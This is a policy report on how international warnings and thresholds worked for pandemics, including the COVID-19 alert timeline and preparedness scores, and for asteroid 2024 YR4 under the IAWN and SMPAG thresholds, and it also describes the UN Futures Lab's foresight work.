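The International Health Regulations are a treaty that requires governments to detect dangerous outbreaks and report them to WHO. After the 2009 influenza pandemic, an expert committee reviewed how the Regulations had worked and concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, led to more reviews. A UN panel led by Jakaya Kikwete, a former president of Tanzania, warned in February 2016 that future epidemics could be far worse.

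In May 2020, WHO's member states asked for an inquiry into COVID-19, which was carried out by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the panel. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions that had made recommendations in 16 reports since 2009. Governments never carried out most of these recommendations.

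Kikwete's panel recommended that the General Assembly immediately create a high-level council on health crises. A UN task force then scaled this down, proposing an independent body that would only report on preparedness, and for a limited time. In May 2018 WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, whose 15 members could assess and criticise governments but had no power over them.

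Money was the other common subject. In 2016, a commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. It estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century, at least 13 times the proposed spending over the same period. According to the Independent Panel, economists expected COVID-19 alone to cost $10 trillion in lost output by the end of 2021.

In February 2018, WHO added "Disease X" to its list of priorities for medical research. The name stood for a serious epidemic caused by a germ not yet known to infect people. WHO meant it to encourage research that would be useful against any new disease, such as vaccine designs that scientists can quickly adapt. The list also included SARS and MERS, which are caused by relatives of the virus that causes COVID-19.

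WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus recalled in allAfrica's *WHO Director-General's remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Pandemic Prevention* (2026) that soon after his election in 2017 he spoke at an event on whether the world was ready for the next pandemic, and answered that it was not.

### What the Monitoring Board asked for in 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk* (2019) came out in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases. The Board warned of "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. It called for seven actions and set measures of progress for each, all due by September 2020:

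| Who had to act | Examples of what the Board wanted by September 2020 |
|---|---|
| Heads of government | A costed national plan, already under way, in every country that had assessed its capacities by July 2019 |
| G7, G20, G77 and regional bodies | Checks on whether members were keeping their earlier promises |
| All countries | A national coordinator in at least the 59 countries that had a plan |
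| Donors, countries and UN agencies | Timelines for a universal influenza vaccine, and options for sharing genetic data on other germs |
| International Monetary Fund and World Bank | Preparedness as part of their regular assessments of countries |
| Donors and WHO's member states | Higher contributions to WHO, and $100 million a year for its emergency fund |
| United Nations | Two exercises, one of them simulating the deliberate release of a lethal respiratory germ |

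None of the deadlines had passed when COVID-19 began, and there is no sign that anyone had fully met a target early. By July 2019, before the report, 102 countries had invited outside experts to evaluate their capacities, but only 51 had a costed plan. In December 2019, donors to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries agreed that it would help at least 25 of them carry out pandemic plans. This was the closest thing to a success and met part of one target, although talks on the fund had begun before the Board reported.

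Governments had already heard much of the Board's advice and can fairly be criticised for not acting on it sooner. For example, the G7 had promised at four separate meetings to help 76 countries build the capacities that the Regulations require, but the Board found that G7 members had not checked whether they were keeping this promise. It would be unfair to blame governments for not meeting the Board's one-year targets within three months. Most of those targets were also for plans, timelines and assessments, which would have provided little protection by themselves.

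A year later the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World in Disorder* (2020) found little progress on any of the seven actions. The board's co-chairs wrote, "Never before has the world been so clearly forewarned".

The 2019 warning was right about the type of disease, but it gave no probability or date. The death toll it gave, based on the 1918 influenza, was much higher than that of COVID-19. Its economic estimate was too low. The Board cited a World Bank figure of $3 trillion for a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, which is less than a third of the loss that economists expected from COVID-19, a milder pandemic.

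### How the preparedness scores did

In October 2019 two American organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, published the first Global Health Security Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It rated 195 countries on a 100-point scale for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40, and the researchers warned that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54.0, and Vietnam came 50th.

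By the end of 2020 the United States had recorded about 350,000 deaths from COVID-19, Vietnam 35 and New Zealand 25.

The problem extended beyond these cases. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, a study from 2020, compared countries' scores on the Index and the outside experts' evaluations with their deaths per million people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a useful measure of preparedness should have a clearly negative correlation with deaths. The study found correlations of 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the evaluations, so countries with better scores tended, weakly, to have more deaths. The Independent Panel also concluded that none of the available scores had predicted which countries would do well.

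Later researchers found that much of this strange result came from how the first studies counted deaths. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed it largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in high-scoring countries. A country with good laboratories also finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, so it looks worse than a country that misses them.

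*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for two of these problems in turn while holding national income constant. It compared death rates 300 days after each country's first reported case:

| Deaths compared | Difference in death rate for each 10 per cent on the Index | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As countries reported them | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
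| Corrected for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

After 100 days, the fully corrected difference was larger, at 16 per cent. Preparedness may therefore have helped most early on, when governments had to rely on what they already had.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between scores and deaths across the United Kingdom and the larger European Union countries changed over time. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). The link had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed, to −0.55. One likely reason is that the virus struck western Europe first and reached many lower-scoring countries further east months later.

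The corrected studies suggest that the Index measured something useful, but the effect of a higher score was small compared with the differences in death rates between countries. The United States scored about 30 points more than New Zealand. If each ten points cut the death rate by 10 per cent, the American rate should have been about 27 per cent lower than New Zealand's, other things being equal, but by the end of 2020 it was about 200 times higher.

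New Zealand, a remote island country, closed its borders, and the Index could not measure whether a government would do so. The Panel thought the scores did not capture political leadership, trust in government or the ability to adapt quickly. The United States ranked first overall but scored zero on public confidence in government. In 2022, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and similarly found that trust in government and in other people predicted lower infection rates better than preparedness scores did. The Index's low average score was a more accurate warning than its rankings, which a government could have taken as evidence that it was safe.

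### From the first cases to the word "pandemic"

The Independent Panel reconstructed the alarm from published studies, interviews and WHO's internal documents:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a puzzling pneumonia patient to a laboratory |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health authorities alert the city's hospitals |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak by three separate routes |
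| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genetic sequence becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that people are infecting one another |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and splits over whether to recommend declaring an emergency |
| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
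| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls COVID-19 a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

Detection worked well once Wuhan's authorities had alerted the hospitals. A Chinese business publication reported the alert the next morning. Health officials in Taiwan and an automated system that scans the internet for signs of disease picked up the story, and WHO's office in China found an official bulletin the same day.

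The response was slower over the next month. A scientific institute in Wuhan had sequenced almost the whole virus by 2 January 2020, nine days before a sequence became public. There were already signs in December that the disease passed between people, but officials waited for firmer evidence. WHO told governments that human-to-human transmission was possible, but the Independent Panel argued that it should have told them to assume it, as a precaution with any new respiratory disease. WHO was cautious because the International Health Regulations required it to verify reports and base its advice on the available evidence.

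A "public health emergency of international concern" was the highest alarm the Regulations allowed. WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one after hearing a committee of experts, and the affected country may put its case to them. The Panel judged that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, about eight days before the declaration. Most countries did little for much of the 41 days between the declaration and WHO's first use of the word "pandemic", and the Panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

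### Why the declaration moved so few governments

The Independent Panel gives two main reasons. Many governments did not understand how serious the threat was or know what to do about it. Waiting also seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences remained uncertain.

The way WHO raised the alarm encouraged both mistakes. It had declared five such emergencies since 2009, and the one for polio had been in force since 2014, so a minister could not tell from the label that this outbreak could close every school in the country. The committee said countries could still stop the virus with strong measures, but it also advised against travel restrictions. WHO could recommend action but not require it, and governments were not committed to act at any threshold. Some officials may also have remembered 2009, when critics accused WHO of exaggerating an influenza pandemic that turned out to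 be mild.

Waiting was harmful because cases grew exponentially. Known cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, doubling roughly every five days. At that rate, a government that waited one more week would have faced almost three times as many. Some of that growth came from better testing, but early testing also missed many infections because countries mostly tested people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from China.

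Many governments acted in March, probably persuaded more by television pictures from Italy than by WHO's use of the word "pandemic", which the Regulations did not define. Hospitals in northern Italy were already overwhelmed, and Italy had announced a national lockdown two days before WHO used the word. Ministers in other countries could see what would happen if they waited. Using a plainer word earlier might therefore not have made governments act six weeks sooner.

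Governments had much the same information in January and February but responded differently. The Panel studied 28 countries and found that those that acted early and on many fronts did much better. Several were in East and South-East Asia, where the SARS epidemic of 2003 had led governments to create central health agencies and clear chains of command. The Panel chose the 28 partly because they had low, middling or high death rates, which makes it easy to credit the successful countries' policies in hindsight. But the Asian reforms came years before COVID-19, so hindsight cannot explain them. They suggest that people who had lived through a similar outbreak found the warning easier to believe.

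Some countries believed the warnings and wanted to act but could not find supplies. Many had used up the stockpiles they built after 2009 and not replaced them. By March 2020 manufacturers could meet only about 60 per cent of the demand for protective equipment, and by April 75 countries had imposed controls on exports of medical goods.

### Research that was ready in time

Vaccine research is the best evidence that some of the earlier warnings helped. After Ebola, WHO drew up the list of priority diseases that later included Disease X and worked on faster clinical trials and data sharing. In 2017, several governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines against diseases that companies had little commercial reason to work on. It soon began funding a MERS vaccine at Oxford University.

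The Independent Panel reports that CEPI began sponsoring COVID-19 vaccines at Oxford and at Moderna, an American company, as early as 20 January 2020. There were then fewer than 600 known cases, and WHO had not yet declared an emergency. Oxford's researchers could adapt their MERS vaccine design instead of starting again, and British regulators approved the new vaccine in December.

CEPI cannot take most of the credit for how quickly COVID-19 vaccines were developed. The first vaccine that Britain approved, from Pfizer and BioNTech, did not depend on CEPI's money, and all the leading vaccines drew on decades of research into HIV, Ebola and cancer. The American government also spent far more than CEPI once the pandemic had begun. Still, CEPI already had staff, money and research partners, so unlike governments that had only received reports, it acted within weeks.

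### New rules and an unfinished treaty

Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The main change to the alert system was to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely or likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and requires a coordinated international response. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but the United States had rejected them.

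The new level should make it clearer when an outbreak is exceptionally dangerous. It does little to speed up the alarm, because WHO must still consult a committee and governments may still ignore the result. The Monitoring Board had asked in 2019 for ways to mobilise countries before a full emergency. Negotiators discussed an earlier, lower level of alert but left it out.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's yearly meeting of governments, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. According to WHO, it is legally binding, but only for countries that ratify it, and none can do so until governments finish an annex on sharing dangerous germs and the products that scientists make from them. The Agreement will take effect only after sixty countries ratify it.

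The annex would set the terms under which countries that find a new virus quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Under the main Agreement, manufacturers that take part would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Poorer countries have good reason to want this in writing, because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines. When the Panel reported in 2021, fewer than 1 per cent of people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

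Governments missed their May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. In July the African countries and the European Union each proposed a system. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), both would use binding contracts with users and a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO. They differ on where to keep samples and data, who may access them and when the duty to share benefits begins. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each company.

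In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". They reached no consensus, but delegates thought their positions were getting closer, and some saw no reason to hurry (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another round in November, governments repeated that they would finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

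The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, pays for work in poorer countries, mainly on disease surveillance, laboratories and training. It launched in late 2022 and awarded its first grants in July 2023. Donors initially gave it about $2 billion. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that international funding for preparedness was about $10 billion short every year.

### The Monitoring Board's last report

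In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board said in *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) that the world was no safer from pandemics than a decade earlier. The Board believes that new initiatives have brought improvements, but that political division, environmental damage and more travel have cancelled them out. Development aid has fallen to its lowest level since 2009.

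The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's best evidence is on access to vaccines. Mpox vaccines took almost two years from the start of the outbreak to reach the low-income countries that needed them, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines. The Board's broader claim that outbreaks are becoming more damaging is harder to establish, because its full report, *A World on the Edge* (2026), compares the effects of six international emergencies, and COVID-19 was so much larger than the other five that it would dominate any trend.

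The Board's mandate ends in 2026, and it wants governments to replace it with a permanent, independent monitor. A survey in the Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) supports the need for one, describing current monitoring as fragmented, underfunded and largely dependent on countries' own reports. A new monitor would have to measure more than the old scores did. In 2021, the Panel recommended that countries run regular drills and fix the weaknesses they find. These drills would test how officials make decisions under pressure.

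World leaders discussed pandemics at the UN on 25 September 2026. A draft of their declaration, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (United Nations, 2026), welcomes the new rules but describes the world as "still insufficiently prepared". The General Assembly later adopted the declaration with three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*).

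### Whether warnings or disasters caused the changes

All the main international reforms of the past twenty years followed an outbreak that had already frightened governments:

| Reform | Outbreak before it | What experts had contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Health Regulations, 2005 | SARS | About ten years of talks, which SARS brought to a quick end |
| WHO's emergencies programme, 2016 | Ebola | Recommendations from review panels |
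| CEPI, 2017 | Ebola | Proposals for vaccine research before an outbreak |
| Monitoring Board, 2018 | Ebola | A proposal for a more powerful council |
| Pandemic Fund, 2022 | COVID-19 | Repeated calls for more money, including in 2016 |
| Amended Health Regulations, 2024 | COVID-19 | The Independent Panel's criticism of the alarm |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | The Independent Panel's call for a new treaty |

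The table omits the warnings of 2018 and 2019 because no comparable reform followed them before COVID-19. They came too late to show what governments would eventually have done. Governments had a decade to act on the reviews after 2009, but some of those reviews' recommendations led to no action until Ebola or COVID-19 made the subject urgent.

Experts had more influence over what governments did after a disaster than over whether they did anything. Ebola made governments willing to spend money, but the idea of preparing vaccines against diseases that had not yet caused an epidemic came from scientists. It was probably the most valuable reform on the list. Advisers who want to influence the next reforms should therefore have detailed proposals ready before the next outbreak, since governments may be willing to listen for only a year or two.

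The annex will show whether governments can finish a reform after fear of pandemics has faded. Respondents to the UN's 2026 risk survey were much less worried about pandemics than respondents in 2024. By the new deadline, more than seven years will have passed since doctors in Wuhan sent off their sample.

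## Asteroid warnings and agreed thresholds

Space agencies and astronomers have agreed in advance what should happen if an asteroid might hit Earth. By contrast, when WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19, no government had promised to take any particular action in response. The asteroid agreement is the clearest international example of a trigger based on probability, although respondents to the UN's risk survey thought institutions were less prepared for space events than for any other risk. Astronomers first used the trigger for a real asteroid in January 2025.

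### Two bodies and three thresholds

The arrangement grew out of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, where governments discuss space law and cooperation. A UN team recommended creating two groups, and the UN endorsed the idea in 2013, according to *Scope, objectives and first results of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (Drolshagen, Kofler and Koschny, 2021).

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) finds and tracks asteroids and warns governments about dangerous ones. In February 2025 it had 61 members from 28 countries, including observatories, space institutions and individual astronomers (*Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*). The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists mainly of national space agencies, which work out how spacecraft could deal with a threat. NASA coordinates IAWN, and the European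 Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG. Neither group is part of the UN, but the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs passes IAWN's warnings to member states.

In February 2017 SMPAG accepted three thresholds, which it explains in SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) (NEO stands for near-Earth object):

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
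|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Emergency planning begins on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The 1 per cent threshold is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late. Planning on the ground starts at a higher probability because astronomers can by then better identify the places at risk. The 20-metre limit reflects the explosion of an asteroid about 18 metres wide over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, which injured more than 1,500 people. Space missions need the longest notice because a spacecraft may first have to study the asteroid.

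The probability needed to trigger a warning does not fall as asteroids get larger. The thresholds call for a warning about a 15-metre asteroid with a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth, but not about a 10-kilometre asteroid with a 0.9 per cent chance, even though the larger one could end civilisation. Astronomers would surely raise the alarm about it anyway, but the thresholds suit asteroids that could destroy a city better than those that could cause a global catastrophe.

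### The warning about 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. If it had been on course to hit Earth on that approach, nobody would have had any warning. Three centres, run by NASA, ESA and a group in Italy, calculated a chance of about 0.05 per cent that it would hit Earth when it returned in December 2032.

The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose through January. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a NASA review that drew on interviews with 36 specialists, reports that the centres' estimates ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 per cent around 21 January. The centres then compared their data and methods. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025) explains that they agreed small differences were acceptable but that they should all cross 1 per cent at the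 same time. This kept governments from receiving conflicting warnings, but it also meant that triggering the warning took some human judgement.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 January | All three centres put the chance above 1% |
| 28 January | NASA notifies American emergency, military and diplomatic officials |
| 29 January | IAWN sends SMPAG and the UN its first warning outside an exercise |
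| 30 January | The UN office passes the warning to member states |
| 5 February | SMPAG decides that it is too early to recommend missions |
| 18 February | NASA's estimate peaks at 3.1%; the other centres' estimates are 2.8% and 2.3% |
| 21 February | The chance is below 1% |
| 24 February | IAWN reports a chance of 0.004% and sends the all-clear |

The warning, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), gave a 1.3 per cent chance of impact and a likely size of 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid at the larger end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The places at risk lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. IAWN explained that the chance could rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely fall below 1 per cent, so officials had reason not to panic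 when the chance did rise.

By then the asteroid had become so faint that only large telescopes could follow it. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, credit IAWN with helping observers share schedules, which let them avoid unnecessary duplication while still checking one another's measurements. Observations in the second half of February from some of the world's largest telescopes ruled out an impact. Without them, governments might have had to wait until 2028, when the asteroid would next be visible from the ground.

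The formal warning deserves only part of the credit, because many astronomers were already tracking 2024 YR4 before its chance of impact reached 1 per cent. In 2004, before either body existed, astronomers briefly estimated an almost 3 per cent chance that a much larger asteroid, Apophis, would hit Earth in 2029. They ruled out that impact within days by finding Apophis in older images. A radar specialist told Borzych that the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact by 2024 YR4 early too.

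SMPAG did not follow its own threshold so closely. The chance of impact was above 1 per cent, the possible impact was less than eight years away and the asteroid was probably more than 50 metres wide, so SMPAG should have started planning missions. Instead, SMPAG (2025) called specific recommendations "premature" and continued to monitor the asteroid. Its members treated the thresholds as guidance and expected to lose little time by waiting until late April or May, when they would have the most data.

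This was a sensible decision, since the chance of impact was likely to fall, but if it had kept rising, the three months of planning lost by waiting might have mattered. NASA engineers later examined a mission that would launch in December 2025 to study the asteroid and perhaps deflect it. The engineer who led the work concluded that nobody could currently prepare such a mission so quickly.

### Why the chance rose before it fell

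Astronomers cannot measure an asteroid's position and speed exactly, and small errors grow over the years. Their prediction for 2032 was therefore a long strip of possible positions. Suppose that the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along the strip. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the chance of an impact is Earth's width divided by the length of the strip:

| Strip of possible positions | Calculation | Chance of impact |
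|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km, including Earth | 12,700 / 1,000,000 | 1.3% |
| 400,000 km, including Earth | 12,700 / 400,000 | 3.2% |
| Shorter, and no longer including Earth | No overlap | 0% |

The asteroid's path stays the same while the estimated chance of impact changes. Better measurements shrink the strip of possible positions. As long as Earth is still in the strip, it takes up a larger share of it, so the estimated chance rises. The chance drops to zero once astronomers can rule out the part of the strip that contains Earth.

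It would be wrong to conclude that astronomers should have announced a higher figure from the start. When the strip is 1,000,000 km long, there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that a later strip of 400,000 km will still include Earth, and a 60 per cent chance that it will not. The average of the possible later estimates is therefore the same as the first one:

0.40 × 3.2% + 0.60 × 0% = 1.3%

If impact estimates are well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 asteroids given a 1 per cent chance of impact will miss. Asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 hit Earth about once in 5,000 years, so Farnocchia calculated that one of that size should reach a 1 per cent chance about once in 50 years. Warnings about smaller asteroids should be more common, and Borzych reports that two new observatories are expected to find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes do. Officials may soon stop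 paying attention to warnings if they see each miss as a mistake.

### The possible Moon impact

As the danger to Earth disappeared, the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon rose to about 4 per cent. Barbee, Caldwell and Harwell (2025) note that debris from such an impact could increase the number of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit by up to 1,000 times for a few days, possibly threatening astronauts and satellites. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor impacts on the Moon, so no threshold applied.

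ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see the asteroid. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results, which shrank the strip of space where the asteroid was likely to pass. To hit the Moon, the asteroid had to pass through a stretch of space about 2,600 km wide. The earlier prediction was centred about 8,500 km outside that stretch, with a standard error of 23,000 km, which gives a chance of impact of about 4 per cent. The new prediction was centred about 20,000 km outside it, with a standard error of only 720 km.

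NASA (2026) now expects asteroid 2024 YR4 to pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface. Farnocchia (2026) reports in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* that the observations behind this estimate also rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

### What other risks could borrow

The probability estimate is the hardest part of the asteroid warning system to copy for other risks. Astronomers know the laws that govern an asteroid's motion, three centres can check one another's calculations, and a few weeks of observations can settle whether the asteroid will hit Earth. Experts on AI or engineered diseases can give probabilities, but they disagree widely and have no similar way to find out who is right.

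A trigger can also be based on something people can count. For example, governments could agree to act when a new disease has spread between people in three countries, or when an AI system passes a particular test of dangerous skills. Aid agencies already use flood and drought forecasts as triggers for releasing money.

Regular practice is much easier to copy. SMPAG was in the middle of an exercise about an invented asteroid when the real warning arrived, and NASA had to tell American officials in its emails, "This is not an exercise." The exercise divided mission planning into separate packages, which NASA's delegate found very useful, according to SMPAG's *Summary of Ad Hoc Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. It left some questions unsettled, including what equipment the spacecraft would carry, partly because the agencies had little time to spare. IAWN also learned from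 the real warning, and when another asteroid briefly caused mild concern in April 2025, it tested faster alerts to observers.

Nobody profits from hiding an asteroid, and any country with a good telescope can check the data. By contrast, foam makers concealed their use of CFC-11, and AI companies largely decide which safety results to share. A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourists. Agreed thresholds for acting on these dangers would need inspections or independent monitoring, because the people who hold the evidence may prefer not to trigger a response.

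Acting was easy, which probably explains most of the success. IAWN's warning required a few messages and some telescope time, and it committed no government to anything. SMPAG's members used their discretion as soon as a threshold required more work. Governments were similarly unwilling to accept an automatic Emergency Platform in the Pact for the Future. Automatic triggers are therefore most promising for easy first steps, such as sharing data, convening experts or increasing surveillance. The lower level of pandemic alert that negotiators left out of the International Health Regulations could have triggered such steps.

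### Who would authorise a deflection

There is no agreement on who would decide whether to deflect an asteroid. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group can recommend a mission, but only a few governments could launch one. NASA showed in 2022 that crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid can change its orbit. Nuclear explosives could push much harder, but the *TTX5 reference sheet*, written for an American exercise, notes that nobody has demonstrated them for this purpose and that international law restricts their use.

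Deflection could also endanger people who were not previously at risk. A push usually moves the expected point of impact across Earth's surface before moving it off the planet. If 2024 YR4 had been heading for West Africa, a mission that pushed too weakly might have moved the impact to India. Governments in both places would want a say, and one might prefer evacuation to a risky deflection. The Outer Space Institute (2023), a Canadian research group, has noted the need for an agreed way to resolve such disagreements.

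The Security Council could authorise a mission if no permanent member vetoed it. The UN's space committee decides by consensus, and in 2026 its members could not agree even on their own report, according to the Secure World Foundation, which works on space policy. SMPAG has a working group on legal questions (*Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*, October 2025).

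The agreed thresholds cover warning and planning, but not launching a deflection mission. Governments have not agreed on how likely an impact must be before someone launches one, who would pay for it, or who would compensate a country if a failed deflection redirected the asteroid towards it.

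## The UN foresight network and the evidence on foresight

Strategic foresight is meant for questions where nobody can calculate the odds the way astronomers could for asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth. Such questions include how AI will affect the UN's work by 2035 and whether governments will still be paying for that work. Since 2023, a small team called the UN Futures Lab has helped UN bodies use foresight. Participants often find foresight exercises valuable, but there is much less evidence that their organisations make better decisions afterwards.

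### From an informal network to the Futures Lab

The heads of UN organisations coordinate their work through the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, whose committee on programmes first discussed foresight in October 2018. A year later the committee spent a day on a pilot exercise about the future of work in sub-Saharan Africa, taking account of migration and climate change. According to the Board, the exercise confirmed that foresight was relevant to the committee's work, but this was the committee's judgement of its own exercise, based on a single day.

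The committee also welcomed an informal Strategic Foresight Network, which UNESCO led from early 2020. Its members shared experience, ran classes on methods such as scenarios and contributed to the committee's work on duties to future generations. In March 2023 the committee agreed to replace the network gradually with a more open "community of practice", which the Futures Lab leads and UNESCO coordinates. By the end of 2024 the community had reached about 2,250 people across the UN, according to the UN Futures Lab (2024).

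Guterres's office set up the Lab in 2023, as he had proposed in *Our Common Agenda*. Its central team, with staff in New York, Geneva and Nairobi, trains officials, publishes a guide to foresight methods and helps UN organisations write their strategic plans. The Secretary-General's office chairs the steering committee, the UN's project services office employs the team, and the head of the Lab attends weekly meetings with the Secretary-General's staff.

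The Lab does much of its work with other organisations. It and the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) presented an AI tool for horizon scanning in 2025, according to UN DESA's *DESA Highlights Report 2025* (2025). The two also ran online seminars in which people from 21 UN organisations wrote scenarios about the future of governance. The UN Futures Lab and International Science Council's *Futures Thinking and Strategic Foresight in Action* (2025) collects 14 case studies from the Global South.

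### What the Lab costs and how it measures success

The Lab asked for $1,877,529 for 2025, about three times the yearly budget of the Scientific Advisory Board. Staff accounted for 83 per cent of it. The UN Futures Lab set itself more than thirty targets, including these:

| Measure | 2024 | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the community of practice | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| UN organisations supported | 30 | 35 |
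| Horizon scans published | 3 | 15 |
| Effectiveness of support for policy-makers' decisions | 10 | 20 |
| Increase in the resilience of the multilateral system and in "foresight-driven global governance" | 30 | 50 |

The last two measures matter most and have no unit. The Lab planned to assess them through interviews, case studies and similar methods. But a reader cannot tell what a score of 30 for the resilience of the multilateral system means, or how a team with a budget of under $2 million could raise it to 50 in a year. One of the Lab's questions for its evaluators was how far its work led to "behavior change or new policies", which is a much better test.

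The Lab depends on voluntary contributions, and its finances looked fragile from the start. The project document mentions a contribution from Spain, but its list of risks states that the central team has no donors. Staff rated this risk as "unlikely" and its impact as "extreme".

Money has since become scarcer throughout the UN. Just Security's *The Results of UN80* reports that the organisation cut 2,900 posts at the start of 2026 after steep falls in funding from governments, especially the United States. Many donors also cut voluntary funding for development and humanitarian work in 2025, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the quick* (2026). It is unclear how much the Lab itself has lost, but it was still running workshops in September 2025. Closing posts gives an agency more reason to think about which work to keep, but leaves its staff less time for day-long workshops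 about the next decade.

### The Declaration on Future Generations

In September 2024, governments endorsed foresight in the Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the Pact for the Future. They pledged to consider the interests of people not yet born, and to use science, data and strategic foresight to plan for the long term. They also want the UN to use foresight more and to help countries that ask for support. The Declaration sets no targets or budget for any of this, so a government could claim to be following it after doing very little.

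Guterres had also proposed a special envoy for future generations, but governments only noted the idea. In 2025 he began UN80, a programme of reform and cost-cutting. The envoy was still a proposal when United Nations University later published *UN80 should help solve long term problems*, which suggests that an envoy could lead a review of whether each UN mandate prepares the organisation for global risks over the next several decades. If Guterres leaves office without appointing an envoy, the decision will pass to his successor.

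The General Assembly plans to review the Declaration at a high-level meeting in the session that begins in September 2028. Without targets, governments will mostly be able to report activities. An envoy could make the review more useful by asking each government beforehand to name one decision it changed for the sake of future generations.

### One exercise from start to finish

The Lab supported seven UN strategic plans in 2024 and more than five in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)'s *Strategic Foresight Workshops Concept Note & Programme* (2025). The ITU, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies and sets technical standards for telecommunications, held two workshops with the Lab to help prepare its plan for 2028 to 2031.

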